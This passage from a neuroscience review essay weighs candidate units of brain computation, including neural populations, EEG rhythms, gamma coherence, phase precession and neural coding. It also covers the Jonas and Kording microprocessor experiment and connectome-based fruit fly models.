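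Supporters of the strong principle regard a neuron's apparent preference as a by-product of its role in the population. If a neuron fires just before a mouse turns left, they would say that it contributes heavily to the population's trajectory for a left turn. *Shared dynamics, diverse responses* (2025) describes a possible example. Genkin and colleagues recorded from the premotor cortex of monkeys judging colours. The neurons' firing patterns varied widely, but the researchers could explain them with a model in which each neuron i fires at a rate fᵢ(x). The decision variable x is the same for every neuron at a given moment, and only the function fᵢ differs. The differences between neurons thus need not reflect separate computations.

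However, a cell that receives a concept cell's spikes responds to them regardless of which trajectory they belong to. *The geometry of cognition* still treats studying single neurons as essential for understanding what they respond to.

### Why have dendrites at all?

Humphries argues that the properties of individual neurons pose a problem for the strong principle. Networks of point neurons can approximate any trajectory of the relevant kind if they have enough cells and the cells feed their activity back to each other. If the trajectory is all that matters, it is unclear why real neurons have dendrites that combine their inputs nonlinearly, or why mouse cortex has so many types of neuron. One survey found 117 types there, while most network models have no more than two.

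One possible answer is that dendrites let a brain produce the same trajectory with fewer cells. In the feature-binding problem, one cell with nonlinear branches computed what otherwise took three point neurons. A unit at one level doesn't make the parts below it useless, just as instructions on a chip don't make transistors useless. Humphries's objection is therefore not a refutation, and he suggests treating it as a research programme. But it does count against the idea that neuroscientists can ignore everything below the population.

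### Where a population ends

Deciding which neurons belong to a population is also difficult. In The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population*, Humphries observes that the word usually means whichever neurons an experimenter happened to record together. Electrodes give populations of a few hundred neurons, calcium imaging up to a million, and brain scanners many millions. He compares this usage to defining a human population as everyone visible from a helicopter.

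Anatomical borders don't establish where one population ends and another begins. The areas of cortex for touch and movement have different names and slightly different patterns of gene expression, but synapses connect them directly in both directions. Humphries proposes a boundary based on dynamics. Two groups of neurons would form separate populations if activity within each depended mainly on its own members and only weakly on the other group. One way to make this precise is to use the null space, the set of directions in which the first group's activity can change without affecting the second. If there are many such directions, the two groups are largely independent.

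Such boundaries would move, for example, in slow-wave sleep, when neurons across many millimetres of cortex begin to oscillate together and groups that were independent while the animal was awake merge. Humphries regards this as an advantage, because the brain's organisation does change. But he also concludes that a group defined in this way resembles a species more than a population, since it is defined by its lack of interaction with other groups. He thinks the neural population may be only a useful fiction.

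That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A traffic jam has no sharp edge and the cars in it keep changing, but it still delays them. Humphries's argument counts more strongly against the idea of a fixed unit, especially because neuroscientists have no established method for finding the boundaries he proposes.

A population might still have a natural size if adding neurons eventually stopped adding information, as some theoretical work on correlated neurons predicts. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, looked for such a limit in recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 visual neurons from each of five mice. The mice saw striped patterns tilted at angles between 43 and 47 degrees. Fluctuations that many neurons share can limit the information about the tilt, but only if they move the population's state in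 nearly the same direction as a change in tilt does. In these recordings, the alignment was too weak to impose a limit. Extrapolating to larger populations, they found that the information keeps growing, though more and more slowly. In one mouse, doubling the number of neurons would multiply the information by about 1.4. These calculations assume an ideal observer who can combine the activity of all the neurons, which a real downstream cell may not be able to do.

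### Testing the population as a unit

Population activity comes closest to being sufficient when behaviour is simple. When the sea slug *Aplysia* flees, five to eight dimensions account for 80 per cent of the variance in the activity of recorded neurons in its motor system, and Humphries reports that adding more did not improve predictions of the motor output. In other cases, a summary with few dimensions loses too much information. It leaves out neurons that fire independently of the rest, and modelling work suggests these may respond most consistently in visual cortex. It also blurs spike times, and shifts of a few milliseconds in motor neuron firing can alter movement in insects and songbirds.

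The leech provides some of the best evidence on the test of use. Humphries describes an experiment by Kevin Briggman and others on a cluster of neurons that can produce the commands for either swimming or crawling. Some neurons behaved very differently before the two movements, but raising or lowering their voltage had no effect on which movement followed. The researchers then chose the neuron that contributed most to separating the population's two trajectories. Lowering its voltage made swimming more likely, and raising it made crawling more likely. By analyzing the population, they had found a cause that they missed when studying individual responses. But they manipulated a single neuron, and its connections might explain the effect without reference to a trajectory.

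Populations fail the counting test because researchers don't agree on their boundaries. The 10,000 neurons in a recording of mouse visual cortex could be one population, several, or a small part of one, since the area contains about half a million neurons. Even with agreed boundaries, a population's state changes continuously, so there are no separate events to count. Researchers could count its dimensions instead, but the result would depend on the time step they used.

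## EEG rhythms and other brain oscillations

Electrodes outside neurons record the combined activity of many cells as a single voltage, which often rises and falls in regular waves. Some neuroscientists think that these waves organise the brain's computation and that one cycle is a natural unit of it. Others regard the waves as a by-product of neural activity, with no role in computation.

### What the electrodes measure

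EEG records voltage at the scalp, and the local field potential (LFP) is the slow part of the voltage that an electrode picks up inside the brain. Both signals come mostly from synapses. When an excitatory synapse opens its channels, current flows into the dendrite there and out elsewhere along the cell, which creates a small voltage difference in the surrounding fluid. As *Computational Models in Electroencephalography* explains, the pyramidal cells of the cortex stand side by side at right angles to its surface, so their voltage differences can add up. Spikes contribute little to EEG because they last about a millisecond and rarely coincide. Synaptic responses last tens or even hundreds of milliseconds, according to *The Application of Electro- and Magneto-Encephalography in Tinnitus Research*, so they overlap more easily.

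Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans*, review studies that recorded from inside and outside the skull at the same time in people with epilepsy. An old rule of thumb holds that an epileptic discharge must involve at least 6 square centimetres of cortex to show up on the scalp. Early simultaneous recordings were roughly consistent with this. Scalp electrodes detected 90 per cent of discharges covering more than 10 square centimetres, 10 per cent of those covering less, and none below 6. The human cortex has an area of roughly 2,000 square centimetres, and 6 square centimetres of it contain about 50 million neurons.

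Those neurons also have to act together, at least slightly. The combined signal of N independent neurons grows only as √N, because most of their fluctuations cancel, so 50 million independent neurons produce a signal about as large as 7,000 perfectly synchronised ones. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the signal is as large as that of 16 million synchronised neurons. Brake, Duc and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in detailed simulations, reported in *A neurophysiological basis for aperiodic EEG and the background spectral trend*. Even 16 billion neurons, as many as the whole cortex contains, would produce no detectable EEG if their inputs were random and independent, because the signal's power would be about 10,000 times too low. A correlation of 0.06 to 0.12 between close neighbours, fading over a few millimetres, would be enough to make the signal detectable.

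EEG therefore mostly shows activity that many neurons share. If a billion cells each did something different, EEG would record almost none of their activity.

### Frequency bands and spectral peaks

Researchers classify brain waves by frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The first four ranges below come from *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia*, and the gamma range comes from an international glossary in *Traduzione e adattamento alla lingua italiana del glossario dei termini*.

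| Band | Frequency | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | up to 4 Hz | deep sleep |
| Theta | 4–7 Hz | drowsiness |
| Alpha | 8–12 Hz | relaxed, with eyes closed |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | active concentration |
| Gamma | above 30, up to 80 Hz | visual cortex during viewing of a strong pattern |

The limits of the frequency bands are conventions. *Functional analysis within latent states* puts alpha at 7 to 14 Hz and warns that the standard bands don't correspond to distinct functions. In rats, "theta" means a rhythm of 6 to 11 Hz, which overlaps with human alpha.

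A signal can also have power in a band without any rhythm there. A power spectrum shows how much a signal varies at each frequency, and brain signals vary at all of them, more strongly at the low ones. *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity* describes the spectrum as a sloping background with peaks on top:

log₁₀ P(f) = b − χ log₁₀ f + peaks

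Here P(f) is the power at frequency f, b sets the overall level, and χ sets how steeply the background falls. Each peak is a bell-shaped bump around one frequency, and only a peak suggests a rhythm. If there are no peaks and χ rises from 1 to 1.5 while b stays the same, power at 10 Hz falls by 68 per cent. Someone who measured only the alpha band would then report that an alpha rhythm had weakened, even though there was no alpha rhythm to begin with.

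This problem occurs in real experiments. In two sets of EEG recordings, *Revisiting Post-stimulus Theta Activity* (2026) found that a change in the background explained apparent increases in theta after a stimulus. A drop in alpha remained after correction for this change. Brake and colleagues recorded EEG from people as they received propofol, an anaesthetic that prolongs inhibitory synaptic currents and so changes the whole spectrum. After correcting for this effect, they found that only delta power rose within seconds of the loss of consciousness.

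Even a peak in the power spectrum doesn't prove that the brain is generating a rhythm. Van Bree, Levenstein and colleagues point out in *Decoupling Measurements and Processes* that a regular series of sounds causes a regular series of separate responses, which looks like an oscillation in the recording. They reserve the term "oscillation" for processes driven by an oscillator, which has a preferred frequency and keeps going for a cycle or more after the input stops.

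### Theta phase and a rat's position

While a rat runs, the LFP in its hippocampus oscillates about eight times per second. This is the theta rhythm, and each cycle lasts about 125 milliseconds. A place cell's firing rate rises as the rat approaches the centre of the cell's place field and falls as it leaves, so the same rate can occur on the way in or on the way out.

John O'Keefe and Michael Recce reported in 1993 that spike timing can remove this ambiguity. They found that a place cell fires late in the theta cycle when the rat enters the field, and a little earlier in each successive cycle. Neuroscientists call this phase precession, where phase means position within the cycle, measured in degrees. The total shift ranged from 100 to 355 degrees in different cells, and phase correlated better with the rat's location than with the time since the rat entered the field. *Hippocampal Sequences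 During Exploration* gives about 180 degrees as typical for a single crossing. If a crossing takes one second, or eight cycles, the cell's spikes come about 22 degrees, or 8 milliseconds, earlier in each cycle.

Because many place fields overlap, phase precession also makes place cells fire in a particular order. *Neuronal sequences during theta rely on behavior-dependent spatial maps* describes how cells with fields centred behind the rat fire first in each theta cycle, followed by cells with fields progressively further ahead. A stretch of path that takes the rat a second or more to run is thus compressed into a sequence of spikes lasting about a tenth of a second. *Theta-phase dependent neuronal coding during sequence learning in human single neurons* (2021) reports phase precession in people learning a series of pictures, so it isn't limited to rats or to navigation.

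According to *Disorganization of Oscillatory Activity in Animal Models of Schizophrenia*, several studies have predicted a rat's location better from phase than from firing rate alone. The researchers could measure phase against a recording of the theta wave, but a downstream cell receives only spikes and would have to judge their timing against spikes from other cells. This may not require a regular wave. Bats have no continuous theta rhythm, yet in 2018 Tamir Eliav and colleagues found cells in the bat hippocampus that fired at particular phases of irregular voltage fluctuations, and some showed phase precession. This suggests that a cell's timing relative to its neighbours is what matters, and that a regular cycle is one way to keep their firing in order.

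### Gamma rhythms and communication between areas

Inhibition in a patch of cortex can rise and fall about 50 times per second, which is called a gamma rhythm. The cells there are then easiest to excite for a few milliseconds in each 20-millisecond cycle. In 2005 Pascal Fries proposed that this rhythm controls which signals get through. Spikes from another area have a strong effect if they arrive while the receiving cells are excitable, but little effect if they arrive when inhibition is high. Two areas could therefore communicate better when their gamma rhythms are aligned, without any change in their wiring. Fries called this "communication through coherence", where coherence is a measure, from 0 to 1, of how consistently two signals keep the same phase relationship.

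Conrado Bosman, Fries and others tested the idea in 2012 with electrodes on the surface of monkeys' brains. They showed two stimuli that activated separate sites in the primary visual cortex (V1) but the same site in V4, a later visual area. When a monkey attended to one stimulus, V4 synchronised mainly with the V1 site for that stimulus, at 60 to 80 Hz. That V1 site's gamma frequency was also 2 to 3 Hz higher than the other's.

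Supratim Ray and John Maunsell raised a serious problem for the theory in 2010. They found that gamma frequency in monkeys' V1 increases with the contrast of what the animals see. When contrast varied across a large image, groups of neurons only 0.4 millimetres apart had different gamma frequencies. Rhythms at 40 Hz and 50 Hz drift through every alignment ten times per second, so they can't keep a channel open for long. Ray and Maunsell concluded that gamma is a poor candidate for communication, at least in V1, and that it arises from local interactions between excitation and inhibition. Others have tried to make these frequency differences part of the mechanism. *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* suggests that a slightly higher frequency may give an attended or conspicuous stimulus its advantage.

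Outside the visual system, gamma coherence between areas can be very weak. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* reports coherence of 0.2 to 0.25 between two regions of the hippocampus, and less than 0.1 above about 60 Hz for an important input from the neighbouring cortex. Theta coherence over similar distances often exceeds 0.7. In a simple model, separate gamma generators that share only a theta rhythm produced the same low gamma coherence. *Cell-Type and State-Dependent Synchronization* found gamma rhythms within each of four areas of the rodent brain but no significant gamma locking between them.

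Coherence could also result from communication. If area A sends rhythmic spikes to area B, the spikes cause synaptic currents in B with the same rhythm, so the LFPs of the two areas will be coherent even if coherence does nothing to help communication. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* acknowledges this objection and says that definitive causal evidence for the theory is still lacking. There is better evidence for one part of the mechanism. In 2009, Jessica Cardin and colleagues used light to make inhibitory cells in the whisker area of mouse cortex fire in a gamma rhythm, and found that the response to a whisker movement depended on when in the cycle the whisker moved. This showed that a strong gamma rhythm can gate an input, but the experimenters had imposed the rhythm themselves.

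### Cycles of perception

A third proposal is that the brain samples sensory input periodically. If the excitability of sensory neurons rises and falls with a slow rhythm, the brain is more likely to detect a faint stimulus at some moments than at others. *The functional significance of delta oscillations in cognitive processing* describes each cycle of an oscillation as a processing window with a beginning and an end.

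Ayelet Landau and Fries looked for such cycles in behaviour in 2012. People watched two stimuli and tried to detect a small change in either one. A flash beside one stimulus drew their attention there, and the change came after a variable delay. After a flash on the right, accuracy for each stimulus rose and fell about four times per second, and it was high for one when it was low for the other, so attention seemed to alternate between them. After a flash on the left, accuracy rose and fell faster, 6 to 10 times per second.

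Geoffrey Brookshire argued in 2022 that the usual statistics can't support this conclusion. Researchers typically shuffle the time points in their data and compare the real results with the shuffled versions. Shuffling destroys every kind of order, so a slow, irregular drift in accuracy can pass for a rhythm. When Brookshire reanalysed published data with methods that allow for such drifts, the evidence for rhythms disappeared. Landau, Fries and two colleagues replied that Brookshire had simulated irregular behaviour incorrectly and that the original method rarely gives false positives. The dispute resembles the one over spectral peaks in EEG, and van Bree and colleagues recommend the same caution for both.

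Even a proven rhythm in accuracy would not prove that the brain perceives in discrete samples. A person's chance of noticing something could rise and fall smoothly between, say, 60 and 70 per cent while perception remained continuous.

### Is there one pattern across the whole cortex?

In a 2015 version of the theory, Fries suggested that gamma rhythms carry signals forward from sensory areas and slower alpha and beta rhythms carry signals back toward them. Forward and backward connections start largely in different layers of the cortex, so the two kinds of rhythm might also dominate in different layers.

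Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024), in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, reported such a pattern in 14 cortical areas of five macaques. They used probes that recorded the LFP at many depths at once. Gamma power (here 50 to 150 Hz) was highest in the upper layers, and alpha-beta power (10 to 30 Hz) in the deep layers. In some areas they marked the probe's position with tiny lesions and found that the power of the two bands crossed over in or near layer 4, where much of the cortex's sensory input arrives. Marmosets and humans had a similar pattern, but mice differed more. The researchers relate the pattern to the hypothesis that every area of cortex is a variation on one standard circuit, which would be the fundamental unit of computation.

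The team could identify the pattern by hand in 61 per cent of 810 recordings from six of the areas. Their algorithm, FLIP, found it in 64 per cent, and a more flexible version, vFLIP, found it in 81 per cent.

Mackey, Duecker and colleagues (2024) then tested the claim on their own recordings from auditory and visual cortex in *Is there a ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*. They could measure the pattern in 61 to 64 per cent of the recordings and called it common but not universal. The crossover marked layer 4 correctly in only 29 to 33 per cent. The Transmitter's *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain-wave claim* reports that FLIP's success rate at finding layer 4 ranged from 8 per cent in the visual cortex to 40 per cent in one auditory area.

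The original team replied in Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues (2025), *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies*. They reanalysed the critics' data and found the pattern by hand in 66 per cent of recordings (42 of 64). A revised algorithm, vFLIP2, found it in 78 per cent of the critics' recordings and 80 per cent of their own, but not reliably in recordings whose layers they had shuffled. They also objected that Mackey and colleagues had located layer 4 from electrical responses, not from the tissue itself. In 18 probes with tissue evidence, vFLIP2's crossover was on average 0.08 millimetres from the centre of layer 4.

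The two groups therefore disagree more about whether to call the pattern ubiquitous than about how often it appears. In the recordings where the pattern doesn't appear, noise or a badly angled probe could be hiding it, or that patch of cortex may lack it. An average over many probes can't distinguish between these explanations. The disagreement about layer 4 is harder to dismiss. The original team had tissue evidence from only three probes in V1, where alpha-beta power peaked below the cortex, perhaps because the electrodes picked up signals from a neighbouring area.

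Even a universal pattern would be weak evidence that the cortex computes with rhythms, because layers with similar cells and connections would produce similar voltages whether or not any computation depended on them.

### Whether electric fields affect neurons

van Bree and colleagues argue that the question of whether rhythms cause anything mixes up measurements and processes. An LFP is a measurement. It changes if the experimenter moves the reference electrode, and it has no effect on the brain. But the electric field that the electrode detects is a physical process, and it could affect the neurons within it.

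Neuroscientists call such effects ephaptic. A field of 1 volt per metre typically changes a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, a tiny fraction of the change needed to bring it from rest to threshold. Van Bree and colleagues report that making a silent neuron fire takes a field of 20 to 100 volts per metre. But when a neuron is already close to firing, fields of 0.5 volts per metre can shift the timing of its spikes, and one study found shifts at 0.2. The brain's own fields can be stronger, at about 1 to 2 volts per metre during slow waves in the cortex and 2 to 20 during certain brief events in the hippocampus. In another experiment, activity spread along a slice of hippocampus even after researchers had blocked its synapses and gap junctions.

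These figures make it likely that fields have some influence on spike timing, but it is much less clear that the brain uses that influence. *Fields or firings* quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who holds that spikes and the transmitter they release are by and large the causes that matter between neurons on the relevant timescale. Van Bree and colleagues also suggest that some circuits may be arranged in a way that minimises ephaptic effects, much as engineers try to prevent interference between wires.

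Rhythmic stimulation can help test whether brain rhythms affect behaviour. In one trial that van Bree and colleagues describe, a weak alternating current over the front and side of the head changed people's reaction times in a memory task at 6 Hz but not at 35 Hz, and the effect depended on whether the currents at the two sites were in phase. This shows that the brain's own 6 Hz rhythm affects memory only if the applied current acts as that rhythm does. In 2022 Matthew Krause and colleagues found reason to doubt that assumption. When they applied such currents to monkeys, neurons that had been firing independently of the brain's rhythms synchronised with the current, but neurons that already followed a rhythm often became less synchronised. In 2023 Marisol Soula and colleagues reported that light flickering at 40 Hz did not engage the natural gamma rhythms of mice.

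Stimulating particular cells gives a more specific result. Joshua Siegle and colleagues (2014) used pulses of light to synchronise inhibitory neurons in the touch area of mouse cortex at 40 Hz. The mice became better at detecting faint touches when the touches came at the right time relative to the pulses. This is good evidence that rhythmic inhibition can affect perception. But the light altered the timing of the inhibitory neurons' spikes, so the effect could come entirely from spikes and synapses, with the electric field as a by-product.

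### Why a brain rhythm is not a clock speed

Neurons may be more likely to fire at one phase of a brain rhythm, but they can fire at other phases, skip cycles or fire several times in one. A 10 Hz alpha rhythm or a 40 Hz gamma rhythm therefore doesn't divide the brain's activity into 10 or 40 steps per second, as a clock would in a chip, where storage elements update only on the clock signal. The barn owl can also detect differences of about 10 microseconds in when a sound reaches its two ears, which is 1/2,500 of a 40 Hz cycle.

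The rhythms also vary over time and between parts of the brain. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* notes that gamma frequency changes rapidly, for example as a rat runs faster, and *Distributed and dynamical communication* says that gamma looks regular and sustained only after researchers average many trials. Several rhythms can occur at once. Quanta Magazine's *Surprisingly Complex Waves Reveal the Brain’s Inner Workings* (2026) describes complex waves that travel across the human brain, so different places reach the same phase at different times. Alpha weakens when people open their eyes, which is when a clock for visual processing should be needed.

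A rhythm's frequency is not enough to calculate how many operations the brain performs. Nobody knows how many occur in one gamma cycle, and a rhythm in 50,000 neurons can have the same frequency as one in 50 million.

### Rhythms and the three tests

Rhythms do worst on sufficiency. Many different arrangements of active neurons can produce the same voltage at an electrode, so researchers can't infer from the voltage what the individual cells are doing. *Cortical oscillations reflect opponent ensemble dynamics through coordinated multifrequency activity* describes, for example, pairs of LFP patterns with nearly the same mix of frequencies but opposite relationships to local population activity. Adding a rhythm's phase to a record of spikes can improve predictions, as it does for a rat's location, but a record of every spike might already contain the same information.

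The experiments by Cardin, Siegle and their colleagues provide some evidence that the brain uses rhythmic inhibition, but they don't separate the effect of the rhythm from the effect of the spikes that create it. To do that, an experimenter would have to change the regularity of the inhibition while keeping its total amount and its timing relative to the stimulus the same.

The number of cycles in a brain rhythm depends on how the observer records and counts them. A 10 Hz alpha rhythm in both halves of the visual cortex could count as 10 cycles per second if the halves are counted together, or 20 if they are counted separately. Gamma comes in short bursts, and there is no agreed threshold for where a burst starts. Two observers who place the reference electrode differently will also record different waves from the same brain.

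## Why the evidence has not singled out one unit

No candidate unit passes the tests of sufficiency, use and counting in every circuit, and decades of experiments have not eliminated any of the candidates. Some of the reasons for this are practical and may disappear as instruments improve, but others would remain even if researchers could record everything.

### One stimulus changes every candidate

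The candidates are parts of one physical process, so they usually change together. Suppose a light makes a neuron fire 10 times per second instead of 5. Twice as many spikes arrive at its synapses, which release transmitter more often. The dendrites that receive the transmitter become more likely to produce NMDA spikes, and the state of the population changes. If many neighbouring cells respond together, the EEG may change too. An experimenter who recorded any one of these would find that it changes with the light.

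Even within one cell, a stronger input changes both the firing rate and the delay of the first spike. *Survey of temporal coding* adds that a fluctuating input makes nearly any neuron fire mostly when the input is rising, so the pattern of its spikes can carry information too. Finding more information in one of these features isn't a reason to prefer it, because nobody knows whether a given circuit favours precision, reliability or resistance to damage.

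Experimenters can sometimes separate the candidates by imposing an artificial pattern of activity. The survey describes electrical stimulation whose timing produced sensations related to flutter, pitch, colour, taste or pain. Some flickering black-and-white patterns also make people see colours that depend on the timing of the flicker. These effects show that timing can influence perception, but not that the brain normally relies on it. In some places, the candidates also vary independently without intervention. At a strongly depressing synapse, for instance, a fivefold increase in spikes may raise the total response by only 15 per cent. Such cases are more informative than recordings in which all the candidates increase together.

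### What each instrument leaves out

No existing method records all of a neuron's inputs together with its output in a living animal. Each method captures some candidate units well and misses others.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes beside neurons | spikes from hundreds of cells | inputs that cause no spike |
| Electrode inside a neuron | rapid voltage changes in one cell | which synapses caused them |
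| Calcium imaging | slow signs of activity in thousands of cells | exact spike times and most inhibition |
| Voltage imaging | rapid changes in cell bodies and dendrites | most of the cells that supply the input |
| Electron microscopy | the synapses in a block of tissue | all activity, because the tissue is dead |
| EEG | activity shared by millions of cells | what any one cell is doing |

A neuron might have 10,000 input synapses, each from a different cell in a visual area of 500,000 neurons. Researchers who record 10,000 randomly chosen neurons in that area will capture only about 200 of the inputs. They won't know which recorded neurons are inputs without also mapping the wiring, and even then they won't know which spikes released transmitter.

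Nobody can yet measure the dynamics of every neuron and synapse in a circuit, even in the fruit fly, whose wiring is known in detail (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024, *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*).

The recording instrument limits which units a study can provide evidence for. A researcher with an electrode beside a cell can find a code in its spikes but not in its dendrites. Humphries makes a similar complaint about populations, which often consist of whichever neurons the experimenter happened to record. This problem may shrink with time. In the worm *C. elegans*, Randi and colleagues have already activated neurons one by one and compared the effects with the wiring diagram. But better recordings would not show which of the recorded signals the brain uses.

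### Information that the brain may not use

An experimenter may be able to use the activity of a mouse's visual cortex to tell which picture the mouse is seeing. The activity must contain information about the picture, but the rest of the mouse's brain might not extract it. The experimenter also has advantages the mouse lacks, including a list of the possible pictures and a record of when each one appeared.

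Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues that the habit of saying neurons "encode" things often misleads neuroscientists. One reason is that interpreting a neuron's response requires details of the experiment that the response does not include. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times per second for a vertical bar and 20 times for a tilted one. Its rate seems to encode the angle, but a fainter vertical bar might also produce 20 spikes per second, so an observer can infer the angle from the rate only if they already know how bright the bar is.

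Brette adds that a code has meaning only in relation to things whose meaning is already known. An animal has no list of these meanings and has to learn about the world from how its sensations change as it acts. Spikes act on other cells, whose activity feeds back on the first ones and changes what the animal does and senses next, but experiments also tend to treat the brain as a chain from stimulus to response.

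The journal published 27 commentaries on the article, and Brette responded in *Neural coding: the bureaucratic model of the brain* (2019). One exchange concerned heart cells, which spike more often when a person runs. By the usual standard, their firing rate encodes running speed. The commentators Schultz and Gava objected that this is not a reasonable coding analysis, because it doesn't identify the appropriate variables. Brette replied that what makes an analysis reasonable is what needs explaining.

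Other commentators, Lehky and Sereno, proposed looking at populations of neurons and the relations between their responses. This could solve the problem with the bar. Suppose a second neuron prefers the tilted bar, so that the pair fires at 40 and 20 for the bright vertical bar, 20 and 40 for the tilted bar, and 20 and 10 for the faint vertical bar. The ratio gives the angle regardless of brightness. Brette objects that only the observer notices such relations. But a third neuron that the first excites and the second inhibits could fire for both vertical bars and stay silent for the tilted one. The relation would then affect the brain without any observer, although researchers would still have to find such a neuron.

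Gallistel instead used behaviour to defend neural coding. He argued that an animal navigating by the sun has to combine the sun's direction with the direction it wants to travel, so its brain must represent both angles. Brette thinks this attributes the scientist's calculation to the animal. Even if Gallistel is right, his argument shows only what the brain keeps track of, not whether it does so with spikes, firing rates, synapses or molecules.

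Some defenders of neural codes count a pattern of activity as a code only if the brain uses it. *Time Is of the Essence* (2022) reserves the term for patterns of spikes or other signals that causally drive the brain's computation. Under that definition, decoding a stimulus from neural activity is only a first step towards showing that the activity is a code. Brette also accepts that a communication metaphor can suit sense organs and perhaps the optic nerve, where signals travel mostly one way. The critique weakens much of the evidence for all the candidate units, but it doesn't rule any of them out.

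### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Researchers also don't know what most brain circuits are for, so they can't tell which details they can ignore. For example, the same recording of a place cell would fit two different jobs. The cell's firing rate may be enough if its job is to indicate roughly where a rat is, but the timing of its spikes within the theta cycle may be essential if its job is to help store the order of places along a path.

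In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined how far standard methods can get without such knowledge. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari games. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for real play, so they studied the chip as it started each game.

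They began by removing one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, which the other games happened not to use while starting up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

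Jonas and Kording then counted each time a transistor turned on as a spike. The spike rates of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, as the firing rates of neurons in visual cortex vary with features of an image. But none of the five transistors they presented was directly involved in setting that brightness. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet a group of 64 showed strong shared patterns, as groups of neurons often do.

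Next, they averaged the switching within regions of the chip to imitate the local field potential. The averaged signal had region-specific rhythms and a sloping power spectrum, much like brain recordings. These rhythms were side effects of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

To trace that movement, the researchers used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. The method correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status bits. But it also indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in *Pitfall* it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other small stores.

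Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components matched the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important parts of the chip, but identifying them does not explain how the chip runs a program. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy that engineering students learn, in which transistors form gates, gates form adders, and adders belong to a unit that carries out instructions.

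The failure is especially relevant to the search for a unit because Jonas and Kording had advantages that neuroscientists lack. They knew that transistor switching was the right low-level event, and they could record all of it without noise, but they still could not work out how those events combined into larger operations. Finding the right event to record may therefore be only a small part of explaining what a brain computes.

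The result may not apply directly to brains. A typical neuron has thousands of inputs, and a mammal's brain can usually lose one neuron without obvious effect, while 44 per cent of the chip's transistors were individually essential to all three games. Because the brain has this redundancy, methods that look for patterns shared by many cells may work better on it. Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ greatly, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is smaller, contains one type of transistor and gives the same output every time.

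Jonas and Kording's experiments were also narrow, since they did not vary the chip's inputs or give it simpler tasks. They acknowledge that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists also usually start with a hypothesis. Jeffress had proposed a circuit for comparing the arrival times of sounds, so researchers who studied the barn owl knew that differences of microseconds could matter. The barn owl research suggests that the same methods can work when researchers have a good idea of what a circuit does. Jonas and Kording agree that a correct guess would be fairly easy to test, but point out that the number of possible models of the brain is enormous.

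### Whether there has to be a single unit

The search may also have failed because the brain has no single unit. Brette's response quotes Tony Bell, who called a computer "an intrinsically dualistic entity" because engineers design its physical workings not to interfere with its logic. Evolution did not have to keep the two apart, so natural selection could favor a particular spike width or spread of a chemical between cells if it helped an animal survive.

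The appropriate unit may also depend on the question. Papo and Buldú note that the number of compartments in a dendrite depends on which function a researcher is studying. A thin branch might be one unit for combining inputs but more than one for learning, because the rules for strengthening synapses can differ between its near and far ends. Circuits differ even more. The barn owl's brainstem depends on precise spike times, Purkinje cells control eye movements through their firing rates, and much of the retina works without spikes.

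This pluralism might be premature. *Survey of temporal coding* compares neuroscience today with biology before the discovery of the genetic code. Nearly all organisms use the same code, in which three-letter sequences specify the building blocks of proteins, but a biologist in 1940 could have pointed to the many ways in which organisms inherit traits and concluded that heredity had no common code. Pluralism can also become impossible to refute if its supporters respond to every failed theory by saying that the circuit being studied must use something else.

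Brains may also have evolved to keep some levels separate. Cells constantly replace their proteins, temperatures change and neurons die, so a brain whose behaviour depended on every molecular detail would be unreliable. All-or-none spikes are one way to prevent small disturbances from spreading.

Pluralists, who hold that different circuits have different computational units, can make their view testable by naming a unit for each circuit and predicting which details a model of it can leave out. The evidence supports pluralism across the nervous system as a whole, since the owl's brainstem and the retina clearly work differently. The evidence for pluralism is weaker in the cortex, where similar cells and connections recur in many areas and a common unit is still possible.

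### Fly models with simple neurons

Models of the fruit fly brain show that much detail can sometimes be left out. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used a wiring diagram of the fly's brain to simulate about 127,400 point neurons. In the model, a spike changes the receiving cell's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells, and the predicted transmitter determines whether the voltage rises or falls. The researchers took nearly all the model's parameters from earlier work and left only one adjustable, the strength per synapse.

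They tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with shuffled connection strengths. The model also correctly predicted that bitter tastes would suppress the response.

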